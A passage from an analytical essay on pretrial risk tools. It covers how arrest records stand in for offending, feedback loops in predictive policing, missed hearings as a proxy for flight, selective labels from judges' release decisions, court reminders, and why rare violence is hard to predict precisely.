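In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how unequal arrest rates affect the scores of tools in use. They calculated four scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas: the PSA's two arrest scales, Virginia's pretrial tool, and a British reconviction scale. Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest history, by between 0.5 and 2.8% of each scale's range.

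They then estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest. They started by dividing each demographic group's arrests by its arrest rate, which they took from national surveys of crime victims and drug users. If a group has 30 arrests for an offence and a 10% arrest rate, it has committed about 300 such offences, and 270 are missing from the record. After adjusting for offences by people who had never been arrested, they distributed the missing offences among the people in their sample and repeated the comparison. The gap grew to between 4.5% and 11% of the range. On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, a gap of 11% is about half a point.

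The gap grew because Black people in the data tended to have more arrests for the same number of estimated offences. This need not contradict the NIBRS findings, because Zilka and colleagues included drug offences and drink-driving as well as violence. Their estimate is less precise than its decimal places imply, because they applied national arrest rates to one Texas county and had to assume which people committed the missing offences.

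### When extra information makes a prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more information can make a tool's predictions worse when the tool learns from a proxy label, although developers usually assume that more information can only help.

Suppose a man in Eastside and a man in Westside each have three past arrests. Ignoring wrongful arrests, the Eastside man has probably committed about 4 offences (3 ÷ 0.75) and the Westside man about 7.5 (3 ÷ 0.40). Suppose also that men with records commit 5 offences on average in both neighbourhoods, and that over the next few years each man's offending moves halfway from its past level towards that average.

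| | Eastside man | Westside man |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated past offences | 4 | 7.5 |
| Expected future offences | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The Eastside man will probably be arrested more often than the other man but commit fewer offences. A tool that uses only past arrests gives both men the same score. If the developer adds neighbourhood, the tool predicts arrests better but ranks the Eastside man as riskier, which is the wrong order for their risk of offending.

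The general condition concerns four quantities. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *X* the information already in the model, and *Z* the feature that the developer might add. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out gives predictions of *Y* that are at least as accurate, measured by average squared error, whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

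Here Cov( · | X) is the covariance among people with the same *X*, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. In the example, *X* is the number of past arrests and *Z* is the level of policing. Among men with the same number of past arrests, heavier policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future offences, so the developer should leave neighbourhood out. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a feature can also do harm when the signs agree. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to any feature, the usual advice holds and extra information does no harm.

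Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and their complex model also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated offending, giving each person a probability that depended on age, past arrests and an assumed effect of the district. The simple model predicted offending better when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, while the complex model did better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

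The county's data therefore do not show whether a tool should use neighbourhood. A developer can calculate the sign of the covariance with arrests, but has to assume the sign of the covariance with offences. Leaving neighbourhood out does not remove the bias either. In the example, the simple tool gives both men the same score, although the man from Westside is likely to commit more offences.

### Modelling the offences that nobody recorded

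A developer can model how offences turn into arrests instead of dropping a feature. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) treats each person's offending as an unknown quantity. One part of its model describes how offending varies with neighbourhood and persists over time, and another describes how arrests depend on both offending and policing. The developer supplies *priors*, probability distributions that express what she believes about each of these relationships before seeing the data. The model then uses the arrests to estimate the offending that probably produced them.

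They tried this on artificial data they generated from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' model of arrests and policing. Their method predicted offending better than either the simple or the complex regression, and nearly as well as a regression that could use the true outcomes. Its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood, while both regressions were systematically wrong about some neighbourhoods.

The success depended on good priors. No one can tell from arrest data alone how strongly neighbourhood affects offending or how strongly offending affects arrest. The researchers had created the data, so they knew both values and centred their priors on them. When they deliberately used a wrong value for the effect of neighbourhood, the systematic errors came back. They acknowledge that no one can measure the true crime rate, so predictions of crime from arrests always depend partly on what the modeller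 already believes. Their method does require the modeller to write those beliefs down, so anyone can change them and see how far the predictions move.

They also tested the approach on diabetes, where a diagnosis is the proxy for having the disease. An estimated 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model that used these figures predicted diabetes more accurately than regressions on diagnoses, whether or not those included insurance. They could confirm this because a national survey had measured people's blood sugar.

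A more modest approach is to calculate how much hidden offending it would take to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this in a 2020 paper, using the term "hidden recidivists" for people who reoffended without being arrested. In the Broward County data, COMPAS passes a test of whether Black and white defendants with the same score have the same rearrest rate. The researchers calculated that it would fail if just 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8, were hidden recidivists. If no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, 30 would be enough.

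They did the same for accuracy. COMPAS has about a 69% chance of ranking a white defendant who was rearrested above one who was not. If 5% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, its chance of ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender could be from 63% to 76%. If 12% were, it could be from 51% to 84%, and 51% is hardly better than guessing.

These ranges are wide because they include the most extreme patterns, such as every hidden recidivist having a very low score. A conclusion that 20 hidden recidivists with particular scores could overturn is fragile, but it may still be true. The calculations also assume that the police never arrest anyone who has not offended and, in the main analysis, that they catch every Black defendant who does. Under the first assumption, if some offenders escape arrest, a tool's true precision cannot be lower than its recorded precision, so the low figures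 for the PSA's violence flag may understate its precision.

### From arrests to patrols and back

The chance of arrest, treated as fixed so far, can also change if the police use the records to decide where to patrol.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this possibility in Oakland, California. They compared police records of drug crimes in 2010 with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug crimes clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other parts of the city. They then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur. If the police had followed the algorithm's predictions in 2011, they would have targeted Black residents for drug enforcement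 at about twice the rate of white residents.

To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a simulation in which officers discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and these extra crimes went into the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The article describes the data as arrests, but in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum explains that they were a version of the department's crime reports. The study also did not use predictions that PredPol had delivered to a police force, as the news outlet The Markup (2021) pointed out. The study shows what the algorithm would do with such records, and the 20% increase is an assumption.

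*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn that contains red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the neighbourhood it stands for. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to return.

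If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike. If A has a crime rate of 10% and B a rate of 11%, the police end up sending practically every patrol to B. When the urn model was run with figures from the two areas of Oakland that had the most recorded incidents, the busier area received every patrol, though it should have received 56.7% of them.

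Residents' reports weaken the effect, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the result when the data include both residents' reports and crimes that police discover. In the 10% and 11% example, A should receive 47.6% of patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula gives A 46.4%. The error is small in this example, but when they simulated PredPol's own algorithm with the Oakland data, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reports.

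As a correction, they also propose discarding a larger share of the discovered crimes in the places that police visit most. If A receives 90% of patrols and B receives 10%, the police keep 10% of the crimes they discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, each neighbourhood then adds the same number of records. In simulations, this brought patrols back close to the true crime rates. But it works only if officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is and residents report it in the same proportion everywhere.

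Later studies are more mixed. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received a map of target areas from an algorithm on randomly chosen days and from a human analyst on the others. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

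The Markup notes that PredPol's founders carried out this research. They compared an algorithm with analysts, so the results cannot show that either was unbiased, and they did not look for feedback over time. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime, not drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system relies on arrests or on offences where officers have more discretion.

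*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) draws on data from an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which moved some of the target areas. The software kept calculating the old areas without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents for every 1,000 target areas. There were also signs that recorded traffic incidents rose, and racial disparities in arrests grew for both traffic incidents and serious violence.

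Feedback can therefore either reduce patrols in an area or sustain them. When patrols deter burglaries, fewer burglaries enter the data and the software becomes less likely to flag the area, but when patrols uncover traffic offences, more of these enter the data and the patrols continue.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They found feedback both in predictive software and in the older practice of patrolling known hot spots. The software was less biased on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some of the simulations the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of crime in Bogotá, by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, that relied on victims' reports alone. Districts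 where victims reported less crime received fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates warranted.

All of this research concerns where police patrol, not how the feedback loop affects court decisions. But a heavily patrolled neighbourhood produces more arrests, and the resulting pending charges and convictions can raise its residents' risk scores even if nobody refits the tool. If a developer does refit it, the same arrests also become part of the outcome that the tool learns to predict.

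### Missed hearings as a stand-in for flight

The proxy for flight has a different weakness. Courts hold the hearings themselves, so they know who failed to attend, and the record does not depend on a patrol being nearby. But the record mixes flight with ordinary absence. If *r* is the chance that a person flees and *m* is the chance that she misses a hearing for another reason if she does not flee, then

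chance of a recorded failure to appear = r + (1 − r)·m

Suppose a wealthy defendant has a 3% chance of fleeing abroad and a 2% chance of missing a hearing for some other reason. Another defendant has a 1% chance of fleeing, but he works irregular shifts and has no car, so his chance of missing a hearing for some other reason is 20%. The total chance of a missed hearing is about 5% for the wealthy defendant and about 21% for the shift worker. A tool that predicted missed hearings perfectly would rate the shift worker as about four times the risk, although he is a third as likely to flee.

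The label also depends on what the court does, since the PSA counts a missed hearing only if a warrant or something similar follows. One judge may issue a warrant within the hour, while another waits until the next morning in case the defendant turns up. The same late arrival would then count as a failure only in the first courtroom, just as the same offence might lead to an arrest in Eastside but not in Westside.

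Slow courts also create more failures to appear, because they hold more hearings per case. A defendant with a 5% chance of missing each hearing, independently of the others, has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of two hearings and about a 34% chance of missing at least one of eight. A tool fitted to data from a county that schedules many hearings per case could overstate the risk in a county that schedules few.

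Failure to appear is a better proxy for the federal question of whether a defendant will appear than for the narrower tests of flight in New York and Illinois. Researchers have paid it less attention than arrests. Zilka and colleagues list it as one of three outcomes that risk tools often predict, but they left the PSA's score for it out of their comparison because the Harris County data did not allow a reliable estimate.

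### A proxy that researchers could check

In medicine, researchers have been able to compare a proxy with something much closer to the truth. Many American health systems use a commercial tool to choose which patients with complex needs to enrol in extra-care programmes. Such tools often use predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were less likely to be enrolled than white patients with the same needs. Black patients had lower costs when equally ill because they had less access to health care.

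The researchers could show this because the data included the patients' health as well as their costs. They also found that predicting a more direct measure of need made the selection more accurate and more equal.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to this case using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They fitted two models to future costs. The complex one used 150 facts about each patient, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the simple one used 128 facts about current health. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model identified more of these patients and selected more Black patients. The researchers did not have to simulate the true outcome, as they had with the felony data.

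In the medical case, a low score does the harm because the patient misses out on help, whereas a defendant with a low score goes home. The medical case also had a remedy that is largely unavailable for crime, since a hospital can examine patients who have cost it nothing, but a court cannot list the offences for which nobody was caught. Surveys of victims can estimate the number of these offences, but not which defendants committed them.

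Courts are better placed to improve the label for flight. After each missed hearing, a clerk could record whether the defendant came back within a few days, whether they explained the absence, or whether police had to find them in another state. A developer could then build separate tools to predict flight and ordinary absence, although flight may be so rare that a single county would need many years to collect enough cases.

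## Unobserved outcomes and less restrictive alternatives

Better records of missed hearings would still cover only the people a court releases. Nobody can record what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the data behind a detention rule largely leave out the people it most concerns. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) use the term *selective labels* for data in which judges' decisions determine which outcomes a developer can see.

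### What released defendants reveal about jailed ones

The 150 people in group C of the invented population all have records that imply a 16% risk of a violent offence. In this example, judges also hear information in court that no database contains. Ninety of the defendants have a relative or employer who vouches for them, and their true risk is 6%. The other 60 have recently threatened someone, and their true risk is 31%. The judges release the 90 and jail the 60.

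A developer then has outcomes for 90 people, of whom five or six offend, and the tool gives a risk of 6% for anyone with a record like theirs. A court with a 10% threshold that starts to follow the tool will release all 150, expecting 9 offences, but 24 will occur.

The size and direction of the error depend on why judges jailed people. If they had jailed the 60 for a reason unrelated to risk, the tool's estimate would have been 16%, which is correct. If they had misjudged the risk and jailed the 90 safer people, the estimate would have been 31%.

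Filling in the missing outcomes by assumption does not solve the problem. The estimate for group C falls to 3.6% if the developer assumes that nobody in jail would have offended, and rises to 43.6% if she assumes that everyone in jail would have. The records are compatible with both figures and everything between them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in such labels relies on unverifiable assumptions.

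Real bail data can mislead in the same way. In the cases that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those missed court. The judges set bail for the other 31%, and only 9% of that group missed court. The second rate is lower because fewer than half of the bail group ever left jail. Among those who did, about 20% missed court.

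Detained defendants also differ from released ones in their recorded characteristics. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that 79% of detained defendants had missed court before, compared with 41% of released ones, and that 59% faced a felony charge, compared with 29%. A developer can adjust for these recorded differences, but not for anything that only the judge saw.

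### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, looked for a way round the problem using data on arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They started with about 1.46 million arrests and were left with 758,027 release decisions after removing duplicates, cases that ended or were set aside at the first hearing, and cases that began with a ticket to appear later.

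New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and their outcomes after release are on record.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 850, of whom 136 miss court. The strict judge releases 750, of whom 105 miss court. To test an algorithm against the strict judge, a researcher starts with the lenient judge's 850, whose outcomes are all known, and counts as jailed the 100 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If 45 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 750 include 91 people who did. The algorithm would then have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 14 fewer missed appearances.

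This comparison can show what happens when an algorithm jails more of the people whom lenient judges released, but not what happens when it releases people whom even lenient judges jailed. To simulate a complete policy, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes for those people from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

In their simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges had, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. In a court that jails 28% of defendants, a 41.9% cut would lower the rate to about 16%. In the main New York analysis, "crime" means missed court appearances. The researchers also checked other outcomes and found reductions in every category, including violent crime.

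An algorithm can appear to outperform a judge because it is built for a narrower aim. Suppose a judge releases a woman accused of shoplifting who has a 35% risk of missing her hearing, and jails a man accused of beating his partner who has a 20% risk. If the only label is whether defendants miss court, the judge ranked the two in the wrong order. But the judge may have been thinking about the partner's safety. Judges may also care about racial inequality, which the label leaves out.

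Kleinberg and colleagues answered part of this worry by checking violent crime and racial disparities separately. Those checks cannot cover aims that no database records, such as keeping a woman out of jail because she looks after her father. They also don't settle whether an algorithm should respect the judge's aim. New York's general test concerns flight, so a judge there who jailed the man to protect his partner would have been pursuing an aim that the test omits.

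The simulated gains are specific to their time as well as their place. The simulation compares judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 with those of a court that follows an algorithm perfectly, and New York changed the conditions under which judges can set bail in 2019.

### Later tests of the same judges

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, re-examined the New York cases with weaker assumptions. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan argued that Kleinberg and colleagues, by pooling all the judges, had in effect assumed that every judge had the same preferences and the same quality of private information, and that those preferences did not vary with the defendant. Rambachan instead examined each judge separately and asked whether any preferences, combined with any private information, could explain that judge's decisions.

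The method starts with an upper limit on how risky jailed defendants could have been. For example, lenient judges see 100 defendants with low predicted risk, release 95, of whom 3 miss court, and jail 5. Even if all 5 would have missed court, the total would be 8. A stricter judge sees 100 similar people, releases 80, of whom 2 miss court, and jails 20. The same limit of 8 applies to her group, so at most 6 of the 20 she jailed, or 30%, would have missed court.

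Suppose the judge also releases many people with high predicted risk, and 40% of them miss court. She has then jailed people with a risk of at most 30% while releasing others with a risk of 40%. A harsh judge might jail both groups and a lenient one might release both, but no single view of the harm of detention explains why she jailed only the lower-risk group. She must be misjudging the risks, unless something else about the two groups matters to her.

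Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases and found that at least 20% made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. These judges did not distinguish sharply enough between the defendants with the lowest predicted risks and those with the highest. The researchers found no such mistakes about defendants in the middle. When they counted rearrests as well as missed hearings, the share of judges making mistakes rose to at least 64%.

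The test requires an assumption about which facts a judge's preferences may depend on. In some versions, these are the defendant's race and age, and in others, race and whether the charge was a felony. If her preferences could depend on every recorded fact, no pattern of decisions would count as a mistake. Unrecorded facts can also distort the results. For example, if a judge is reluctant to jail people with families, and those people miss court more often, her leniency will look like a mistake.

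Whether an algorithm should replace judges who make mistakes depended on how many of their decisions it took over. Rambachan measured success as a weighted combination of missed court dates and detentions, and used the worst result consistent with the missing outcomes. Automating only the decisions about the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants never did worse than the judges and improved this measure by up to 20%. Automating every decision reduced it by up to 25% under some weightings. In Rambachan and Ludwig's version, full automation brought no gain, or a loss, when the weight given to a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale. These results are considerably more cautious than the 2018 figures because they do not depend on the assumption that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records.

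Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the variation between New York judges to correct the tool itself. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Because courts assign cases almost at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would match the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but some release 85% or more, so they extended the trend across judges to estimate her rate. For example, if the misconduct rate among released defendants were 27% for judges who release 70%, 29% for those who release 80%, and 31% for those who release 90%, the trend would suggest 33% for a judge who released everyone.

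They estimated the link between each input and misconduct in the same way, then refitted the tool. In their 2024 draft, this correction alone cut the average squared error of the predictions by about 12.5%, compared with a tool trained only on released defendants. That is a substantial gain from the same inputs, but it depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. The correction also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. If lenient judges also impose better release conditions, the correction will be inaccurate.

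None of these methods helps with defendants whom no judge releases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. Where every judge jails such people, a developer has no outcomes from more lenient judges to use, so any risk estimate for them is extrapolated from different kinds of case.

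### The legal test as a comparison of actions

Even complete data on released defendants would not answer the question that the Bail Reform Act puts to a judge, which is whether any condition of release would be enough. To write this down, let *A* be the set of measures available to the court, including release with no conditions and every workable combination of conditions. Let *r*(*a*, *x*) be the chance that a person with characteristics *x* would miss court if released under measure *a*, and let *t* be the highest chance that still counts as reasonable assurance. Then

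detention is permitted only if r(a, x) > t for every a in A

If even one measure brings the risk down to *t*, the court must release her. The conditions must also protect other people, so a full version adds the risk of danger, with its own limit, and the court may detain her only if no measure satisfies both limits at once. A reminder combined with a stay-away order, for example, might satisfy both. The Act's fourteen kinds of condition give 16,384 possible combinations, though few would be relevant to any one defendant.

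The duty to choose the least restrictive sufficient measure can be written in the same notation. If *b*(*a*) is the burden of a measure on the defendant, the judge should

minimise b(a), subject to r(a, x) ≤ t

A system that simply minimised risk would do something quite different, putting everyone under the strictest supervision available whether they needed it or not.

A standard tool reports how often similar people missed court under whatever conditions past judges set, and estimates none of these separate risks. Suppose Dana has a 30% chance of missing court if nobody contacts her and a 15% chance if the court sends reminders. Eric is avoiding prosecution, and his chance is 21% either way. The court's limit is 20%, and half of the similar defendants in the data received reminders.

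| | Risk without reminders | Risk with reminders | Standard tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Eric | 21% | 21% | 21% |

The tool ranks Dana as the greater risk, and a court applying a 20% threshold would jail them both. Under the legal test, the court must release Dana with reminders. It could consider detaining Eric only if nothing else, such as regular reporting or giving up his passport, would reduce his risk. The 22.5% is a correct average of past practice, but it does not describe either of the choices the court has for Dana.

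Estimating each risk separately is difficult because judges give stricter conditions to people who worry them. Suppose supervision cuts one group's risk of missing court from 30% to 20%, while a safer group has a 10% risk without supervision. If judges supervise only the first group, supervised people will miss court twice as often as unsupervised people. A tool that compared the two groups without adjusting for their different starting risks would wrongly estimate that supervision makes people more likely to miss court.

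Court records leave out some of what worries judges. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) treats bail and release without bail as two actions, and allows for an unrecorded factor, such as how responsible a defendant seems in court, that affects both the judge's choice and the outcome. A researcher can vary the assumed strength of this factor to see how much the estimates change. This can show whether a conclusion would hold despite a modest amount of hidden information, but it does not reveal the true effect of bail.

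### What reminders achieve

An experiment avoids this difficulty because it assigns help at random instead of leaving the choice to a judge. Court reminders are cheap and harmless enough to test this way, so the evidence for them is among the best for any alternative to jail.

Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied two changes for people summoned to court over low-level offences in New York City. The first was a clearer summons form, with the date and time at the top and a bold warning on the front that missing court would lead to an arrest warrant. The old form mentioned warrants only on the back. Missed appearances fell from 47% to 40.8%, a relative fall of 13%. The second change added text messages for people who had received the new form, and missed appearances fell from 37.9% to 29.9%, a relative fall of 21%. Together the changes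 led to about 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

Fishbane and colleagues infer that many people who miss court are effectively unaware of the date rather than skipping it on purpose. In their laboratory experiments, members of the public were more likely than criminal justice professionals to think that people miss court deliberately, and this belief reduced their support for making court information clearer.

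*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, some of them charged with felonies. One group received text messages seven days, three days and one day before each hearing, and the other received none. Judges issued warrants at the first court date for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The share jailed over a missed date was 6.2% without reminders and 4.8% with them. Reminders cost about 60 cents per defendant per case.

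Earlier trials of text messages had given mixed results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list the New York trial and four others, by Chivers and Barnes, Lowenkamp and colleagues, Emanuel and Ho, and Owens and Sloan.

| Trial | Defendants | Missed court without texts | Change with texts, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 | No |
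| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 | No |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 20,234 | 37.9% | −8.0 | Yes |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 | Yes |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 | No |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 | Yes |

The first and last rows count warrants rather than all missed appearances. Some of the trials without significant results were probably too small to detect a modest benefit. The two largest effects were among people accused of misdemeanours or municipal violations, few of whom would have been candidates for detention.

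Reminders halve the risk for Dana, but they did not do so in any trial. The largest reduction, 39% in Emanuel and Ho's trial, would lower a 30% risk to about 18%. The 20% reduction in Santa Clara would lower it only to 24%. If the limit were 20%, a risk of 18% would rule out detention, but a risk of 24% would not, at least until the court had considered other measures. An average effect also hides differences between people. A text message can help someone who has forgotten the date, but not someone who has no bus fare or nobody to look after her children, who may need a lift or an evening hearing instead.

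### When jail changes later behaviour

Detention can also have effects that last beyond the trial. A person who loses her job or home while in jail may be more likely to offend after release. The objectives considered so far count every offence that detention prevents before trial but none that it causes afterwards.

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants who happened to have lenient or strict judges, using 421,850 cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. According to Nam-Sonenstein's (2024) summary in *Evidence that a single day in jail causes immediate and long-lasting harms*, the study found that release had no detectable effect on new crime in the two years after the bail hearing. It also found that released defendants were about a quarter less likely to plead guilty or be convicted.

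Nam-Sonenstein, who writes for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, takes this as evidence that detention does not make the public safer. That may be right over two years. But a court may lawfully detain someone to prevent an offence *before* trial, and one would expect a net effect of zero if jail prevented some offences before trial and caused a similar number later.

Newer research from Kentucky, covering 1.5 million people booked into jail between 2009 and 2018, suggests that even short stays do harm. Compared with people released sooner, those held for one day were 24% more likely to be arrested again before their case ended, those held for three days were 45% more likely, and those held for twelve days were nearly 60% more likely. Nam-Sonenstein describes these numbers in the text as the risks themselves, but the accompanying chart shows them as increases in risk. The link with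 missed court dates was less consistent, with increases ranging from 6% after one day to 26% after eleven.

The Kentucky figures are associations. Those who stay longer may be people judges rightly considered riskier or people too poor to pay bail, and either group might have been arrested more often anyway. In Harris County, Texas, another study found that people detained for at least a week on misdemeanour charges had 11% more new misdemeanour charges within a month of the bail hearing than people released earlier. The effect of detention on later crime probably varies with the person and the length of stay. The Philadelphia and Miami-Dade result is the most reliable of the three because it is based on the chance assignment of judges.

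Even a small effect would change a detention rule. Let *q* be the number of extra later offences that one detention causes on average. Holding someone with risk *p* then prevents *p* − *q* offences overall. At a detention price of *c*, detention is worthwhile only if

p > c + q

With a detention weight of 0.10 and a *q* of 0.05, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. In the invented population, holding the 200 people in groups C and D prevents 44 offences before trial and causes 10 later, a net reduction of 34. Holding the 300 people in group B as well prevents another 15 offences but causes another 15, so the net reduction stays at 34. If *q* were 0.07, the threshold would be 17%, and the court should release group C too.

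### Predicting which help works

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) stresses that outcomes depend on organisations' decisions as well as on the people they deal with. A tool could therefore predict which kind of help works for which defendant, instead of who is dangerous. In the notation above, it would estimate *r*(none, *x*) − *r*(*a*, *x*), the reduction in risk from measure *a* for a person like *x*.

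The proposal fits the statute better than a single risk score does, and it gives a judge something to act on. A needless text message also wastes only about 60 cents, far less than a needless detention costs. But the tool could not replace risk prediction entirely. If no measure does much to reduce a particular man's risk, the judge still has to know how high that risk is and whether it exceeds the legal limit.

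The greater obstacle is a lack of data. The Santa Clara trial's estimate of a 2.5-point reduction in warrants had a margin of error of about 1.6 points. For a subgroup a tenth of the size, such as people with a particular kind of charge, the margin would be about 5 points, too wide to distinguish a typical benefit from none. Estimating effects for many subgroups and several kinds of help would require hundreds of thousands of defendants.

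Ordinary records are plentiful but can mislead developers about the effect of an intervention. Santa Clara's messages asked clients to confirm that they would attend court. Of those who confirmed, 2.9% received a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who did not. People who already planned to attend were probably more likely to reply, so the difference may not mean that asking for confirmation works. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left confirmations out of their analysis because the trial could not separate the two explanations.

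Researchers could again use differences between judges, since some order curfews or supervision more often than others. They would have to assume that those judges did not differ in any other way that affected outcomes. That assumption is harder to believe for curfews than for release, because a judge who orders more curfews may also set higher bail.

Courts could produce better evidence. A county with enough bus passes for only half of its defendants could allocate them by lottery and compare attendance, with little harm to anyone. It could hardly use a lottery to decide whether to impose a stay-away order on a man who has threatened his partner. A court that experiments only with people it already releases will also not learn whether the same help would have worked for the people it jails.

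## Whether rare violence can be predicted well enough to detain

When no reminder, curfew or other measure would make much difference, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant as dangerous needs to know how likely that person is to commit a violent offence. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, reports that in most American jurisdictions police arrest only 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. Pollanen argues that current tools cannot distinguish them from other defendants well enough for a "high risk" label to be right even half the time.

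### From the base rate to precision

Suppose 10,000 people come before a court, and 300 of them (3%) would commit a violent offence if released. A tool flags 40% of the 300 and 10% of the other 9,700. That is 120 people who would offend and 970 who would not, so the tool's precision is 120 out of 1,090, or 11%. Its precision is this low, even though it is four times as likely to flag a future offender as anyone else, because far more people would not offend than would.

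The number four here is the *likelihood ratio*. Let *s* be the share of future offenders whom the tool flags, *q* the false positive rate and π the base rate. By Bayes' theorem,

precision = sπ ÷ [sπ + q(1 − π)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all defendants who have a flag and would offend, and the bottom is the share who have a flag. The relationship is simpler in odds, where a 3% chance is 3 to 97:

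precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (s ÷ q) × π ÷ (1 − π)

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an offence by the likelihood ratio, *s* ÷ *q*. In the example, 3 to 97 becomes 12 to 97, which is 11% again. To reach a precision of α, a tool needs

s ÷ q ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

For a precision of 50%, the first bracket equals one, so at a 3% base rate the tool needs a ratio of 97 ÷ 3, or about 32.

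| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% precision | For 50% | For 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen uses 50% as a familiar benchmark and does not claim that the law requires it. The arithmetic is standard in medicine, where most positive results from even a good test for a rare disease are false. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* recounts how Szmukler and others had already applied it to violence by psychiatric patients.

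### How strong the current tools are

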